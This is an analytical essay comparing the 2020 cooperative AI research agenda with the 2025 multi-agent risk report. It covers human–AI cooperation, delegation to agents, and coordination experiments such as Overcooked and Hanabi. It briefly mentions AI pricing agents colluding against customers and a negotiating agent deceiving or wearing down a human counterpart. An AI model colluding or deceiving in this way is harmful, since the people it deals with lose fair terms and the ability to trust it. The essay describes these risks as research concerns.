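# Human–AI cooperation in the cooperative AI agenda of 2020 and the multi-agent risk report of 2025

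## Who cooperates with whom: the distinctions the comparison needs

Cooperative AI is the study of how artificial intelligence can help people, machines and organisations find outcomes that leave them all better off. A December 2020 paper set out the field's research programme. In February 2025, the charity that funds research in the field published a report on what can go wrong when many AI systems interact.

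*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) made the case for the field. Allan Dafoe was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and his seven co-authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They wrote the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, mainly to start conversations. They thought specialists in game theory, human–machine interaction, language processing and online platforms were all working on pieces of one problem without a shared theory. Their proposal (the 2020 agenda) covered cooperation among machines, between people and machines, and among people with help from machines.

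*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), here called the 2025 report, focuses more on dangers than the 2020 paper does. It has 44 authors, including Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson from the 2020 paper. It is the first technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research to improve "the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all". The report sorts the dangers of advanced multi-agent systems into three kinds of failure and seven risk factors, which are conditions such as private information or poor security that make failure more likely. It suggests research to address each.

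A reader of the two texts could conclude, perhaps rightly, that people had an equal place in the field in 2020 and a marginal one by 2025, but that claim is too vague to test. A person can appear in such a text as someone who bargains and decides, or only as the owner of a machine that does so for her. The 2020 text also proposes a field, while the 2025 text warns of dangers, so some topics would drop out even if nobody had changed their mind about people.

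### What makes cooperation a problem

Dafoe and colleagues use "cooperation problem" for situations where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. A footnote gives a stricter definition of cooperation, in which the parties act in a way that leaves at least one of them better off, and none worse off, than something else they might have done. Cooperation in this sense requires that a worse outcome was possible.

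Suppose two neighbours, Ruth and Peter, irrigate from the same well and are in dispute over it. Each can ration water or draw freely. The table gives Ruth's payoff first and Peter's second. The numbers are those Dafoe and colleagues use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook case in which two people each make a sensible choice and together get a bad result.

| | Peter rations | Peter draws freely |
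|---|---|---|
| **Ruth rations** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Ruth draws freely** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Peter rations, Ruth gets 1 by rationing and 1.5 by drawing freely. If he draws freely, she gets −0.5 by rationing and 0 by drawing freely. Drawing freely is therefore better for her whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So both draw freely, the well runs low, and each gets 0, though each would have got 1 if both had rationed. Such a situation is called mixed-motive because the two sides' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Ruth and Peter both prefer rationing together to drawing freely together, but each would most like the other to ration alone.

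Now suppose that Ruth and Peter farm one field together and share the harvest equally. Anything that raises her payoff raises his, so this is a common-interest situation, and neither has any reason to take too much water. They can still fail if each leaves the pump for the other to repair, but talking would settle this because neither gains by lying.

Common-interest failures become serious when the parties cannot talk in time or have never met. Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a partner one has never trained with. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Models without this fine-tuning failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of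 40, although both models had the same goal. The experimenters deliberately chose conflicting conventions, so the result shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they will.

Talk helps much less in the mixed-motive case. Ruth can promise to ration, but the payoffs in the table give her a reason to break the promise, and Peter knows it. A commitment she cannot back out of would help. If she fits a valve that holds her to her ration if and only if Peter keeps to his, Peter chooses between 1 (both ration) and 0 (both draw freely), so he rations. Repetition can have a similar effect, since neighbours who share a well meet again every summer. Bargaining, bluffing, trust and broken promises all belong to mixed-motive situations, so research confined to shared goals does not cover them.

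The 2025 report uses *miscoordination* for failure among agents with the same goal and *conflict* for failure among agents whose goals differ. Conflict includes any outcome in which such agents miss out on mutual gains, so Ruth and Peter's dry well counts even if they never argue. *Collusion* is cooperation that outsiders have good reason not to want, as when two sellers' pricing programs keep prices high at the customers' expense.

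### One well, four arrangements

Ruth and Peter could bring AI into their dispute in several ways. The well and the payoffs stay the same throughout.

| Who deals with whom | Whose interests count | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's agent with Peter's agent | Ruth's and Peter's | AI–AI interaction |
| Ruth with Peter's agent | Ruth's and Peter's | Horizontal human–AI cooperation |
| Ruth with her own assistant | Ruth's | Vertical human–AI cooperation |
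| Ruth with Peter, through an AI mediator | Ruth's and Peter's | AI-mediated cooperation |

**Agent with agent.** A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts. When Ruth and Peter each send an agent to settle the quotas, they remain the principals but no longer take part in the talks. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studies the same arrangement in shopping, where one AI agent bargains for the consumer and another for the business.

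*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models delegation from people to AI agents mathematically. Each person, or principal, delegates completely to one agent. Only the agents act, and the model includes the principals only through their own payoffs, which are separate from the agents'. Delegation can fail through a problem of control, as when a self-driving car takes the motorway although its passenger wanted the beach road, or through a problem of cooperation, as when two cars that each obey their passengers jam the same road.

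Each problem has a part that concerns preferences and a part that concerns competence. For control, Sourbut and colleagues measure how well an agent's preferences match its principal's as 1 − ½*m*(*û* − *u*), where *û* and *u* are the utilities of principal and agent, rescaled to be comparable, and *m* is the size of the difference. The measure is 1 when the preferences are identical and 0 when they are opposite. An agent's competence is 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is the share of the attainable payoff that it misses, given what the others do. They show that even if every agent scores 1 on both measures, the principals can still lose an arbitrarily large amount compared with the best they could have had. The well is a mild case of this, since two competent agents that follow their principals' payoffs in the table both draw freely.

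Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that comes close to this. Fifteen language models had to manage a fishing lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Those models are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

**Ruth with Peter's agent.** Ruth bargains for herself with Peter's agent, which has no obligation to her. Because both neighbours' interests count, the coordination is horizontal, the term Dafoe and colleagues use when two or more principals have preferences to take into account.

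People may treat such a counterpart differently simply because it is a machine. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points, over ten rounds. Any two players could close a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people played every part, so any difference came from the label. In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned £0.725 a round on average, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled "Human". Exclusion from deals accounted for 29% of the gap. The rest came from worse terms in the deals that "AI" players joined, and the gap appeared even when all three players agreed.

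The gap was about the same whether groups had read that the AI acted on its own account (£0.160) or for a person (£0.148), although the data do not quite rule out a modest difference. If this result carries over to real agents, Peter would be at a disadvantage if he sent a machine to talk to Ruth, however well it bargained. Whether it does is quite uncertain, because the game was stylised, the players were an online sample from the United States, and no AI took part.

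Ruth asks her own assistant how much water her tomatoes need, what Peter is likely to accept, and how to word the letter. She is the only principal, and the question is whether the assistant does what she wants. Dafoe and colleagues call this vertical coordination and leave most of it to research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. If that effort succeeds, Ruth and her assistant have a purely common interest.

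However, vertical arrangements also affect people outside them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, each player with private values for the colours. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An Advisor proposed moves, a Coach commented on the player's own moves, and a Delegate played in the player's place. Players could always decline the help. They liked the Advisor best (44%, against 19% for the Delegate), yet only access to the Delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. With the other two, players edited or ignored the model's proposals and made trades closer to those people make unaided. The Delegate's better offers also raised non-users' gains by 21.6%.

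This is one bargaining game, and the gains may not carry over to others, but the design is still instructive. While Ruth uses an Advisor, Peter is still dealing with Ruth. When she switches to a Delegate, he is dealing with a machine, possibly without having had any say in it. If he switches too, the interaction becomes AI–AI, even though the neighbours haven't changed their software.

Human–AI cooperation is cooperation in which at least one person and one AI system are themselves parties. It includes cooperation with one's own assistant and with an agent acting for someone else. Suppose Ruth asks how much water Peter could spare in August. Her assistant should give its best estimate. Peter's agent may have the exact figure, but it has a reason to shade or withhold it, and that reason is stronger the better the agent serves Peter. Progress on alignment makes Ruth's assistant more useful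 to her, but it doesn't protect her from Peter's agent, which may well drive a harder bargain if it is more loyal to him. A count of "human–AI" mentions in a document will combine the two kinds of cooperation unless it records whose agent is involved.

In practice, an assistant may serve more than one party. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, and that designers should also consider non-users. Peter, for example, is a non-user of Ruth's assistant.

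The term "human–AI teaming" covers only human–AI cooperation on a shared task with a shared goal. Ruth and her assistant are a team when they plan the planting, and Ruth and the water company's repair robot are a team when they mend the pump. Teaming describes the goal, while "vertical" and "horizontal" describe whose interests count.

In **AI-mediated cooperation**, the parties are people, and an AI system translates for them, collects their views, or drafts rules they might accept. Ruth and Peter still have to agree with each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation separates this from human–AI cooperation in its grant-making. On its page for applicants, *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, the foundation seeks tools that improve negotiation and collective decisions among people with conflicting interests, and rules out most work on cooperation between individual people and AI systems.

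Mediation also involves a change of standpoint. Someone who advises Ruth wants a good result for her, while an irrigation board that sets quotas for forty farms wants one for the whole valley. Dafoe and colleagues call the board's standpoint the planner perspective. A planner may write rules for farmers or for the agents that farmers send, so the perspective can apply whether or not the participants are people.

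### An agenda and a risk report

Dafoe and colleagues' research agenda sets out what to build or find out, organised around four abilities that help agents cooperate: understanding one another, communicating, making commitments and setting up institutions. Hammond and colleagues write that earlier agendas dealt with the capabilities needed to address failures, whereas their risk report concentrates on how failures occur. They also add the case of unwanted cooperation.

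An agenda would naturally include a mediator that finds quotas both neighbours can live with, but a list of dangers would include it only if it might fail, say by quietly favouring whichever neighbour writes more fluently. Hammond and colleagues also state that they almost entirely neglect the upsides of multi-agent systems, including help for people who want to coordinate. So if the 2025 report covers AI-mediated cooperation less than the 2020 agenda does, the difference in genre may be enough to explain it.

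The same excuse is much weaker for leaving out Ruth's negotiation with Peter's agent. The agent may deceive her or wear her down, and she may short-change Peter because he sent a machine. Omitting such cases from a list of multi-agent dangers would need some other justification. The genres also overlap enough that each document had some room for the other's main subject. The 2020 agenda has a section on the downsides of cooperative skill, such as exclusion and coercion, and the 2025 report proposes research directions for every risk it names.

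## 2020–2021: the place of people in the founding texts

The founders of cooperative AI listed cooperation with people alongside cooperation among machines, but they wrote less about it. They also expected machines to take over much of the cooperating as AI improved.

Dafoe and colleagues expected AI to contribute tools, such as translation software and reputation systems, and agents, such as self-driving cars and personal assistants, which would have to cooperate with both people and other machines. They also hoped for insights into collective choice and social systems. They defined the field as research that helps people or machines improve their joint welfare. This definition covers almost anything people do together, but it doesn't require people to be involved. Their abstract refers to fostering cooperation in populations of "(machine and/or human) agents", so research solely on software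 agents would still count as cooperative AI.

### Six pictures of cooperation

The agenda's first figure has six panels, which its authors use to show how varied cooperation can be.

| Panel | Situation | Part that people play |
|---|---|---|
| A | Two people with a cooperation problem | Both parties |
| B | The same, with a tool such as machine translation | Both parties |
| C | A person and her AI agent, such as an email assistant | The party whose wishes have priority |
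| D | Two pairs, each a person with an AI agent | Principals, who do less of the cooperating as AI improves |
| E | A planner improving policy or infrastructure | The population that the planner wants to help |
| F | Organisations with further cooperation problems inside them | Members |

People have a part in all six panels, at least by implication. Panel D matters most for what came later. If Ruth and Peter are at the top of the picture and their two agents are at the bottom, the neighbours do the talking at first, perhaps with some help. As the agents get better, Dafoe and colleagues expect the centre of the cooperation to move "down" to them, and give fully self-driving cars as an example. The neighbours would then no longer take part in the conversation, though their interests would still count. Dafoe and colleagues were therefore already forecasting a shift of attention towards AI–AI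 interaction in 2020.

None of the six captions describes Ruth bargaining with Peter's agent. If every principal eventually gets an agent, people will face someone else's machine only for a time. That may be why the authors didn't draw this case, though they don't say so. That period could still be long, because some people may well prefer to keep bargaining for themselves. In the chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues, players liked the advisor better than the delegate.

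The forecast also affects the case for the whole field. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition helps those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is only a side effect. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. They also think larger cooperative structures have tended to do better in history than smaller, parasitic ones.

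The argument depends on the gains from cooperation being "widely shared". The outsiders in the texts' examples are mostly people whom other people harm, such as buyers facing sellers who fix prices. If machines become much better at cooperating with one another than with people, people don't share in the gain and the argument no longer covers them. Dafoe raised this worry himself in a later interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that people might get left behind as trading partners and decision makers if AI systems cooperated at machine speed in a vocabulary of their own, and he put investigating such harms at the top of the agenda. He still favoured the research on balance, because he thinks so much depends on global coordination.

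### Partners and populations

In their section on who is cooperating, Dafoe and colleagues treat people and machines even-handedly. They note that separate groups of researchers study cooperation among people, among artificial agents, and between the two, and that findings from one setting may not hold in another. Machines may exchange information faster than people, follow the principles of rational choice more closely, and develop languages that people can't easily read. Cooperation also differs among people, for example between children and adults. A machine working with people will therefore do better if its designers allow for mental shortcuts, culture and personal expectations, and make its movements easy to read. For example, automated cars that coped well with each other had trouble with human drivers who edged forward at junctions.

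This discussion is the agenda's best support for equal weight, because it gives a reason why research on machines alone won't be enough. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* adds that work on cooperation among people will need social psychology, sociology and behavioural economics, since early studies found that an artificial agent can change how a human group behaves. But the discussion is only four paragraphs long, and apart from one passage on communication, the rest of the paper isn't organised around the division between people and machines.

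Dafoe and colleagues also contrast the planner perspective with an individual perspective, in which a researcher tries to get a good result for one party, usually by making that party better at cooperating. They say that the individual perspective tends to concern machines and the planner perspective tends to concern populations of people, though they allow for exceptions, such as a machine that helps an individual person. Usually, then, researchers make machines more skilful and make rules for people. In the valley, a laboratory would train Peter's agent to negotiate, while the irrigation board would adjust the price of water until the farmers used less. Research on making Ruth a better negotiator would also fit the agenda, but it isn't the main focus.

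They think each standpoint needs the other. A board that doesn't know what farmers want will set bad rules, and a farmer who can see the valley as a whole is more likely to propose quotas that everyone could accept. Their example is Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general who wanted people in international relations to speak for the world and not just for their own country.

### People in the four abilities

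Most of the agenda covers the four abilities that help agents cooperate. The agenda divides these abilities into fourteen subsections, none of which is devoted to cooperation between people and machines.

Their example games are neutral in the same way. In one, two researchers choose between problems C and D. Row is happy with either as long as they work together, and Column prefers C. Row's payoff is listed first.

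| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row works on C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row works on D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better with C whatever Row does. If Row knows this, she chooses C too and both get 1. If she doesn't, let *p* be the probability she assigns to Column choosing C. Problem C is then worth 1.1*p* − 0.1 to her on average and problem D is worth 1 − *p*, so she should choose C only if *p* is above about 0.52. If she thinks Column is equally likely to choose either, she works on D alone and gets nothing, even though the two never disagreed about anything important. The numbers would be the same if the players were two programs, or a person and a program. Much of the agenda also applies to people and programs alike, so it is hard to say how many of its pages are about people.

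In its section on understanding, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* deals with people more directly when it discusses preferences. It notes that people can't state everything they want and may not be aware of some of it. Researchers therefore try to build machines that learn preferences from choices, corrections or demonstrations. In an assistance game, the person wants the machine to learn what she prefers, so she helps it and may even become a better teacher. The paper also suggests that trusted AI advisers could help people see the consequences of their actions. Most of this concerns vertical cooperation, between a person and her own assistant.

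**Communication.** People get more direct attention here. Communication needs common ground, background knowledge that both sides can take for granted. Building it takes effort, which is worthwhile only if there is enough to say. Scuba divers, for example, manage with a few hand signals that each have one exact meaning, while a full sign language can express almost anything but takes years to learn. Dafoe and colleagues consider common ground among machines, which often rely on fixed protocols, and among people, who can use machine translation. They call common ground between people and machines "perhaps the greatest challenge".

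*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* calls communication with people the hardest problem but doesn't make it a priority, and spends only a paragraph on it. The paper connects it with the task of building a useful chatbot, a part of the problem that has changed a great deal since 2020. Yet a fluent assistant may write excellent letters for Ruth and still not know what her neighbours regard as a fair share of water. The paper also notes that machines trained together can develop a language of their own, but that such languages usually lack features of human language, such as building complex meanings out of simple parts. Learning to communicate with each other may therefore do little to help machines talk with people.

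"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" makes two further points about communication with people. The first is that machines that could teach people would be very valuable. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any human, would be far more useful if people could learn from its inner workings. The second is that society will have to decide whether machines should declare that they are machines and promise not to deceive. That question is horizontal, because it matters most when the machine belongs to someone else. Players labelled "AI" earned less in the bargaining game by Godazgar and colleagues, which suggests that disclosure could lower earnings.

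**Commitment.** People appear here mostly as examples. The paper discusses constitutions, trade, war, and an agreement in which American states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. AI appears mainly as a tool. Automated contracts and secure hardware could hold parties to their word without a central authority. The paper doesn't consider whether a person could rely on a promise from someone else's AI agent, or the agent on a promise from that person, which seems an important omission. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that machines might make credible commitments to one another in ways that people can't match.

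**Institutions.** Dafoe and colleagues propose that people decide what an institution should achieve and leave its design to an AI agent. For example, the forty farmers in the valley might agree that nobody's crop should fail and that the water table should stop falling. An AI system would then test thousands of quota and pricing rules in simulation and return the one that does best. It could also take in more of what the farmers think than a ballot, which usually records a ranking or a score. Dafoe and colleagues mention Polis, an online platform that also draws on opinions people write in their own words.

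The farmers may be unable to understand the winning rule, or to prove that it will keep working well. The paper therefore asks how much people value democratic procedures for their results and how much for their simplicity and transparency. It takes growing distrust of elections in several countries as a sign that simplicity matters considerably.

The proposal also leaves people a hard step, because the farmers have to agree on the aims before an AI system can design anything, and that is already a cooperation problem. Earlier in the same discussion, the paper cites Arrow's theorem, a 1951 result showing that, in general, no voting rule can meet several reasonable conditions at once unless it makes one voter a dictator. So having people set the aims doesn't settle whose aims the AI system gets. The paper also asks whether such conditions are the right ones for groups that include both people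 and machines, and calls for research on how mixed groups make and enforce norms. These are among the few places where it treats machines as fellow members of a human group.

### The "heart" of the field

According to the section on scope, the "heart" of cooperative AI concerns horizontal problems, and vertical ones are mostly outside it. This focus is a good deal narrower than the paper's definition of the field.

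Suppose Ruth's assistant aims for the largest possible harvest, while she would like to leave some water in the well. Alignment researchers would try to change what the assistant wants. Research on cooperation, as Dafoe and colleagues conceive it, takes each party's basic preferences as given and looks for something better that the parties could do together, so correcting the assistant's goal is largely a job for another field. If the correction works, Ruth and the assistant have purely common interests, which Dafoe and colleagues call an edge case, at one extreme of the range of cooperation problems. If it fails, Ruth needs some means of control, such as an off switch, to make her wishes prevail, but control isn't the main concern of a science of cooperation either.

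Neither remedy works between neighbours. Nobody can settle the dispute over the well by redesigning Peter to want what Ruth wants or by switching him off. They have to bargain, judge each other's honesty and find promises that both will keep. Dafoe and colleagues think that researchers in alignment and human–machine interaction give such problems too little attention, and they want a field that focuses on these problems.

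The division of labour between vertical and horizontal problems is sensible and doesn't in itself exclude people. Ruth and Peter are both principals, so by the paper's definition Ruth's negotiation with Peter's agent is central to the field. But the paper puts human–machine interaction on the vertical side together with alignment, as if a person who deals with a machine were normally its owner, which a passenger arguing with an airline's chatbot is not. Horizontal human–AI cooperation has no panel or subsection of its own, even though the definition makes it central.

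The phrase "edge case" may make cooperation between an aligned pair sound easier than it is, since partners with the same goal can still miscoordinate. Fully aligned interests are at one extreme of the scale, but they may also be very common in daily life.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" shows the same priorities in what it measures. It uses keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent research roughly by the kind of game studied. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), about 10–15% of papers' multi-agent citations went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. The paper argues that AI researchers should spend less time on games like chess and more on games in which both sides can gain. It doesn't count how many of those games had a human player.

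### A paper that started from people

In a footnote, Dafoe and colleagues mention another statement with a similar motivation, *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* by Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020), which they describe as mostly about human–machine cooperation. It is a short paper for the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that publishes white papers to inform policymakers about research needs, and it recommends a federally funded programme on AI and cooperation.

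They expect people to hand more and more decisions to machines, and argue that people need ways to work with AI systems instead of merely living with their decisions. Of their five groups of questions, three are chiefly about people: how AI systems can join human teams, how they can learn what people want, and how people can keep control. The other two can involve machines alone. One is about building a single AI system out of cooperating parts, such as separate controllers for a robot's arm and leg. The other is about markets and rules that would produce good results in an economy of AI systems.

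Bertino and colleagues ask whether a machine that acts on a person's observed preferences is cooperating with her, a question that the 2020 agenda largely sets aside. A person may eat a candy bar today and think that she should go to the gym tomorrow. A machine that only watches what she does will learn about the candy bar and, if it acts for her, will bring her more candy bars. They suggest that the machine may have to ask her what she thinks she ought to want.

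The question also matters for horizontal problems. Suppose Ruth means to save water for her autumn crop but turns on the pump every hot afternoon. An agent that has learned her preferences only from her pump use will bargain with Peter for more water in July and give up the water she needs in September. Even if it bargains very well, she may get a bad deal. Taking preferences as given is convenient for a theory of bargaining, but someone still has to decide which of Ruth's preferences her agent should represent.

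Bertino and colleagues give people more than equal weight, but mainly as the people whom machines serve. They expect many cases of human–AI cooperation to be asymmetric, with the human ultimately in control. But they also warn that a machine that can predict people well enough to cooperate with them can steer them towards decisions that unfairly favour another party, and they want AI systems to cooperate equally well with all parts of society. Their paper shows that a programme centred on people was available at the time, but it came out only a month before the agenda, so it doesn't show that Dafoe and colleagues considered such a programme and turned it down.

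### The comment in *Nature*

In May 2021 the journal *Nature* published a shorter case for the field, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". Four of its six authors (Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel) had worked on the 2020 agenda. Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz joined them.

The University of Waterloo's news article *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021) summarised the argument for the public. AI assistants and recommendation algorithms deal with billions of people every day but understand little about them. Systems that engage badly with people will fail to deliver their benefits and may seriously damage personal and social relationships. The six authors thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, so they called for work on cooperative games, norms, and tools that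 help people cooperate. People appear much earlier in this account than in the agenda, which begins with cooperation problems in general. The difference may be partly due to the audience, since readers of a university news page have more reason to care about the technology they use than about mixed-motive games.

Rohin Shah, in his AI safety research digest *Alignment Newsletter*, sorted the comment's proposals into three categories. The first is cooperation between AI systems, as in the cooperative card game Hanabi and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. The second is cooperation between AI systems and people, and the third is the use of AI to improve cooperation among people, as with machine translation. This is the clearest support for giving human–AI cooperation equal weight, because Shah treats it as a separate category.

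However, the categories don't fully match the agenda's priorities. Shah's central example of human–AI cooperation is assistance games, a vertical problem of the kind that the agenda's scope section leaves largely to others. His second point, that an AI system involved with several people must also understand norms and institutions, is closer to the "heart".

Shah was most hopeful about AI that helps others cooperate, because he thought it had the most room for improvement. He saw the other two categories as almost special cases of this one. An AI system that bargains well for its owner, for example, is itself one of the parties, so it also improves cooperation. This view overlooks the difference between helping Ruth reach an agreement and reaching one in her place, which is the subject of panel D.

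### How far "equal weight" holds

The claim correctly describes the field's stated scope in the 2020 agenda and, on Shah's reading, in the *Nature* comment. Shorter descriptions already varied, though. The Centre for the Governance of AI introduced the work of Dafoe and colleagues as about cooperation "with and between AI systems", which does not obviously include AI that helps people cooperate with each other.

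The amount of space given to people supports the claim less well. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that their review of earlier research leans heavily towards multi-agent systems, because most of them came from that field. Their coverage of people is also uneven. AI-mediated cooperation gets a fair amount of space, with passages on translation, voting, fair division, auctions, reputation systems and the design of institutions. Direct cooperation between people and machines gets a few paragraphs on partners, preferences, common ground and teaching, and most of those concern a machine and the person it serves.

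The founding texts mostly do not give priority to human–AI cooperation. People are the field's intended beneficiaries, and the horizontal problems at its centre can involve them. But the texts leave most of the relation between a person and her own AI system to alignment research, say little about her dealings with other people's systems, and predict that machines will do more of the cooperating as they improve. Only Bertino and colleagues clearly put human–AI cooperation first, and theirs was a separate proposal. Because the 2020 agenda says much less about people bargaining with machines than about helping people agree, it is fair to expect less on bargaining from the 2025 report too.

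## 2017–2026: experiments on machines that cooperate with people

By the end of 2020, experimenters had paired people with programs in bargaining games, a simulated kitchen and a card game, and had found that programs that did very well with their own copies often did badly with a person. These results weakened one reason for concentrating research on cooperation between machines, which was that machines that cooperate well with one another would also cooperate well with people.

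In most of these experiments, the person and the machine have the same goal, so the experiments are about teaming, which Dafoe and colleagues treated as an edge case.

### Why practising with a copy fails

Suppose Ruth and a delivery robot meet head-on every day on a narrow path. Each steps to their own left or right. They pass if both step left or both step right, and otherwise they bump into each other.

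| | Robot steps left | Robot steps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth steps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ruth steps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The robot's makers train it by self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself and does more of whatever earned a reward. If a copy steps left with probability *p*, stepping left earns *p* on average and stepping right earns 1 − *p*. When *p* drifts slightly above ½ by chance, stepping left earns more, so training raises *p*, which widens the difference until the copies always step left. If *p* drifts below ½ instead, they end up always stepping right. Two copies pass each other with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is ½ at the start and 1 when *p* reaches 0 or 1, so every training run finishes with a perfect score.

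Chance alone decides which side a training run ends on. If two firms train robots separately, there is an even chance that one robot keeps left and the other keeps right. Each still scores 1 with its own copy, but the mixed pair always scores 0. Ruth, who has always kept right, also scores 0 with a left-keeping robot, and its makers could not have foreseen this from its training scores. The robot probably won't adjust after the first bump, because its copies stopped bumping early in training and it got little practice with a partner whose habits differ from its own.

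Self-play had nevertheless produced programs that could beat the best human Go players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to explain why a machine that expects perfect play gains from an opponent's mistakes but loses from a partner's. In the competitive game, the machine picks the move that earns it 3 against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the person blunders. In the cooperative game, it picks the move that earns the pair 8 if the person replies perfectly, but the pair gets 1, the worst result available, when the person replies differently.

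Programs can develop odd private conventions in the card game Hanabi. Players work together to build five stacks in the right order, for up to 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the team has a limited supply of hints, such as pointing out which of a partner's cards are blue. A hint can also carry a second meaning that both players know. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, which no person would guess. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, teams of separately trained learning agents scored barely above zero.

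### Preparing a machine for people

One remedy is to train the machine with an imitation of a person. Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and serve it, and both earn the same reward. The team made five kitchens, each with a different difficulty. In one, the cooks keep colliding, and in another, neither can finish a soup alone.

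The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a program to imitate them. They then trained a cooking agent by reward, first with copies of itself and gradually with the imitation program. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation program scored higher than the agents trained without it in three kitchens, and about the same as the best of them in the other two. In some kitchens, people scored higher with this agent than with each other.

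The difference was smaller with real people than with a simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adjusted to them. A team can score reasonably well this way even when the person does nearly all of the adjusting. In one kitchen, the agents kept to a particular route to the serving hatch, and players learned to stay out of the way. In another, the agents moved as if everyone would circulate in one direction, and they kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

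The experiment also did not show why the imitation had helped. The agent may have learned something about people, or it may simply have trained with a less predictable partner. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation was unlikely, but they said training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested a method called fictitious co-play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They worked at DeepMind, and two of them, Kevin McKee and Edward Hughes, had also worked on the 2020 agenda. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three snapshots of each, taken before training, halfway through and at the end. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to do as well as it could with all of them.

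The path to the well shows why this might work. About half of the fully trained partners keep left and half keep right, so no rule can score better than ½ on average at a first meeting. If the robot meets the same partner ten times, though, it can guess once and then copy what the partner did, averaging 9.5 out of 10. A left-keeping self-play robot would score 0 out of 10 with Ruth. Training with a varied population rewards the robot for paying attention to its partner, but this helps only if the robot has time to watch.

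Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play twenty one-minute rounds with different agents and paid them 10 cents for each dish delivered. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with any rival, including an agent trained with a model that imitates people, as in the work of Carroll and colleagues. The fictitious co-play agent needed to practise with unskilled partners, and much of the benefit seems to come from getting used to partners who dither or stand still. In tests with a simulated person, it averaged 10.6 deliveries per round, but only 4.7 if it had practised solely with fully trained partners. Cutting the number of separately trained partners from 32 to 4 lowered the average much less, to 8.4.

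Fictitious co-play trained a good partner for people without any data from people, at least in this game, but it assumes that the person wants what the game rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. A fictitious co-play agent added onions anyway, so the pair produced mixed soups worth nothing. The proposed solution is to include partners with unusual tastes in the training population. Someone still has to think of those tastes, and the list could be very long in a real kitchen or on a real farm.

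Later work made the population more varied in other ways. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the kitchen where both cooks must circle in the same direction. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions beat the average score of 3.25 that people got with an expert human partner, and the margin was barely significant with so few players.

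A third remedy is to stop the machine from relying on arbitrary choices. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and earn a reward only if they pick the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but strangers have no way to agree on which, so they would match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Only the tenth lever stands out, and two strangers who both choose it for that reason earn 0.9 every time.

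Self-play maximises *J*(*π*¹, *π*²), the reward when the two players use strategies *π*¹ and *π*². Other-play maximises the average of *J*(*π*¹, *φ*(*π*²)), where *φ* is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the levers that give a reward of 1. A strategy that depends on the labels does badly because the partner's labels keep changing. On Ruth's path, the only options are left and right, which are mirror images. Without a distinct option like the tenth lever, other-play can't get above ½ in a single meeting.

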